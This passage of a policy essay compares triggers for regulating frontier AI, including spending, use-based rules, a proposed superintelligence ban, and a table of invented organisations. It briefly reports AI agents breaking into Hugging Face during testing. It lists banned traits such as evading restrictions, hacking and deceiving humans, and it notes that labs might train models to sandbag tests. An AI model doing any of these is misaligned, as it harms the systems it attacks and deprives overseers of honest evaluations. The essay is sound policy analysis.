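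The Hugging Face break-in, which happened a year after they wrote, supports their argument. Several OpenAI teams saw early warning signs, but the leaders who ran the July response didn't know about all of them. More tests of the research model wouldn't have fixed that, but it might have helped to require every large lab to have someone who hears about all such warnings and can stop any run.

Spending is also hard to classify. A company can call its researchers product engineers, and the same data centre may train new models and serve customers. A trigger based on all AI research spending would also cover makers of driverless cars, which can spend billions on one task, so the law would still need to define frontier or general-purpose work. A small company that made a breakthrough cheaply would fall below the spending trigger, just as it might fall below a compute threshold.

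### Rules for particular uses

The harm caused by a general model's error depends on how the model is used. An error that would be minor in a poem could kill a patient, and a hospital is much better placed than the developer to know the stakes. Regulators of medicine, transport and employment already understand their own fields. Use-based rules can also treat a narrow scan-reading system and a general chatbot alike when both do the same job, and they leave researchers free to experiment.

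Much of the cost falls on deployers. Suppose 10,000 hospitals, law firms and employers each spend $50,000 assessing the same few underlying models, for a total of $500 million. Five developers could each spend $10 million on thorough tests, for a total of $50 million. Deployers would still need to do some checks, because the developers' tests couldn't cover every setting in which customers use the models. But much of the deployers' spending would go towards repeating each other's work, and they can't see inside the models they are assessing.

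Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules are often more burdensome than rules on models and also hurt developers, because customers delay adopting AI. In 2026, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one, which suggests that legislators have started to take these burdens seriously.

These rules also leave a large gap at AGI labs because they don't cover internal testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't working for a customer. Legislators could declare internal testing a regulated use, but that would amount to regulating developers.

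### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Regulation triggered by a lab's stated aim would have the advantage of applying early. Safe Superintelligence, for example, announced its aim when it had no product, revenue or large model.

The central ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act depends on what a system can do, not on its developer's aim. It would apply equally to a company that built superintelligence while trying to make a better office assistant. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, in a statement that cited the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They introduced it on September 23.

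*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's two-part definition of superintelligence. One part covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a broader ban that would have included AGI. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Even the later wording may set a fairly low bar, because it doesn't make clear which humans a system must outperform. A system could outperform the average person at most tasks without coming near the best people.

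The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

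Other provisions depend on the model or the company. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, Stan reports, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

Intent matters mainly for punishment. The criminal penalties, which could reach 20 years in prison in some cases, would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A person is generally reckless if they knowingly ignore a serious risk, so a developer could be reckless about a model's abilities without wanting to build superintelligence.

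The magazine Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that labs already have. This is supported by the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

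The objection seems right about the bill's text, since it is hard to see how OpenAI's automated research intern could remain legal. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI. It would probably leave many ordinary products alone, but not the leading labs' best models. Supporters may not consider that a flaw, because Sanders wants the industry to "hit the brakes".

A more awkward problem is that some of the listed traits could apply far beyond those labs. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and a protein model might help someone design a biological weapon. Prosecutors would presumably ignore the poker program, but its makers would have to rely on their discretion.

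*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that the law has to act on dangerous steps before a catastrophe, whatever the developer intended, and that it needs clear thresholds, like those nuclear treaties set by prohibiting specific steps. The second half of the bill's definition of superintelligence fails this standard, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity.

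The list of precursors comes closer, but officials can't measure "greatly accelerate" as it stands. They could instead choose a set of research tasks and ban systems that score above a certain level on them without human help. Labs might then train their models to do badly on those tasks, so officials would have to keep some of the tasks secret and replace them often.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain also seeks a ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial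 Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts.

Some legislators have considered narrower restrictions. In September Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill with a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republicans. Such a bill could leave out poker programs and protein models, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill does not.

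### Five organisations under four laws

Suppose a country is choosing among four laws. The first covers any organisation that publicly aims at AGI or superintelligence. The second covers any company that, together with its affiliates, spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The third covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The fourth covers anyone who sells AI for certain sensitive uses, including medicine and the design of biological molecules. The table shows how each law would apply to five invented organisations.

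| Organisation | Yearly AI research | Largest model (operations) | Aim | Company | Model | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AGI lab with little revenue | $1.5 billion | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AGI lab inside a large corporation | $20 billion | 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some products |
| Maker of general-purpose models without the aim | $600 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes | Some products |
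| Maker of biological design models | $20 million | 2 × 10²³ | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deployer selling a medical chatbot | $30 million | Another firm's | No | No | No | Yes |

The law based on aim would miss the third organisation, even though its model might help a criminal as much as an AGI lab's would. It would also cover hobby projects like some of those in the 2020 survey. A lab could avoid the law by changing how it describes its aim on its website. Anthropic wouldn't have much to change, because Amodei already prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". The public would also know less about what labs were trying to build, because labs would stop saying so openly.

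The company law also doesn't cover the third organisation, at least until that organisation spends more. It might needlessly cover a well-funded drug designer such as Isomorphic Labs. A corporation could avoid the law by paying for research at several companies it doesn't control. Alphabet's investment in Discovery Loop is an example of a large company funding research elsewhere, though nobody has suggested that Alphabet did so to avoid regulation.

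The model law does not cover the independent lab, which may be looking for the kind of efficient method that keeps it under the threshold. Other developers could stay below it by distilling larger models or using more computation when running smaller ones. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the independent lab, but also more models that pose little danger.

Separate compute thresholds for biological models can help. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, which would have covered the biology company here. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

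Only the law on uses covers both the biology company and the deployer. But it would do little about a university that gave away a dangerous biology model, because nobody would be selling anything. If legislators defined medicine too broadly, it could also cover software that only schedules hospital appointments. The deployer could try to avoid the law by calling its chatbot a wellness companion and telling customers not to use it for diagnosis. Customers could ignore that restriction as easily as drivers can ignore the one in Tesla's Autopilot manual.

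A law that covered any developer above either the spending or the compute threshold would reach all three makers of general-purpose models, and rules on uses could cover the other two organisations. Adding a test for the developer's aim would not cover anyone else in this example. It would matter for an AGI lab below both thresholds, but such a lab could do much harm only if it made a breakthrough that took unusually little money and compute.

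A lab's aim could still affect what it has to do once it is covered. A regulator could ask every large developer whether it plans to automate its own research, and require more frequent reports from those that do. A penalty for lying would make it harder for a lab to avoid those reports by changing its publicly stated aim.
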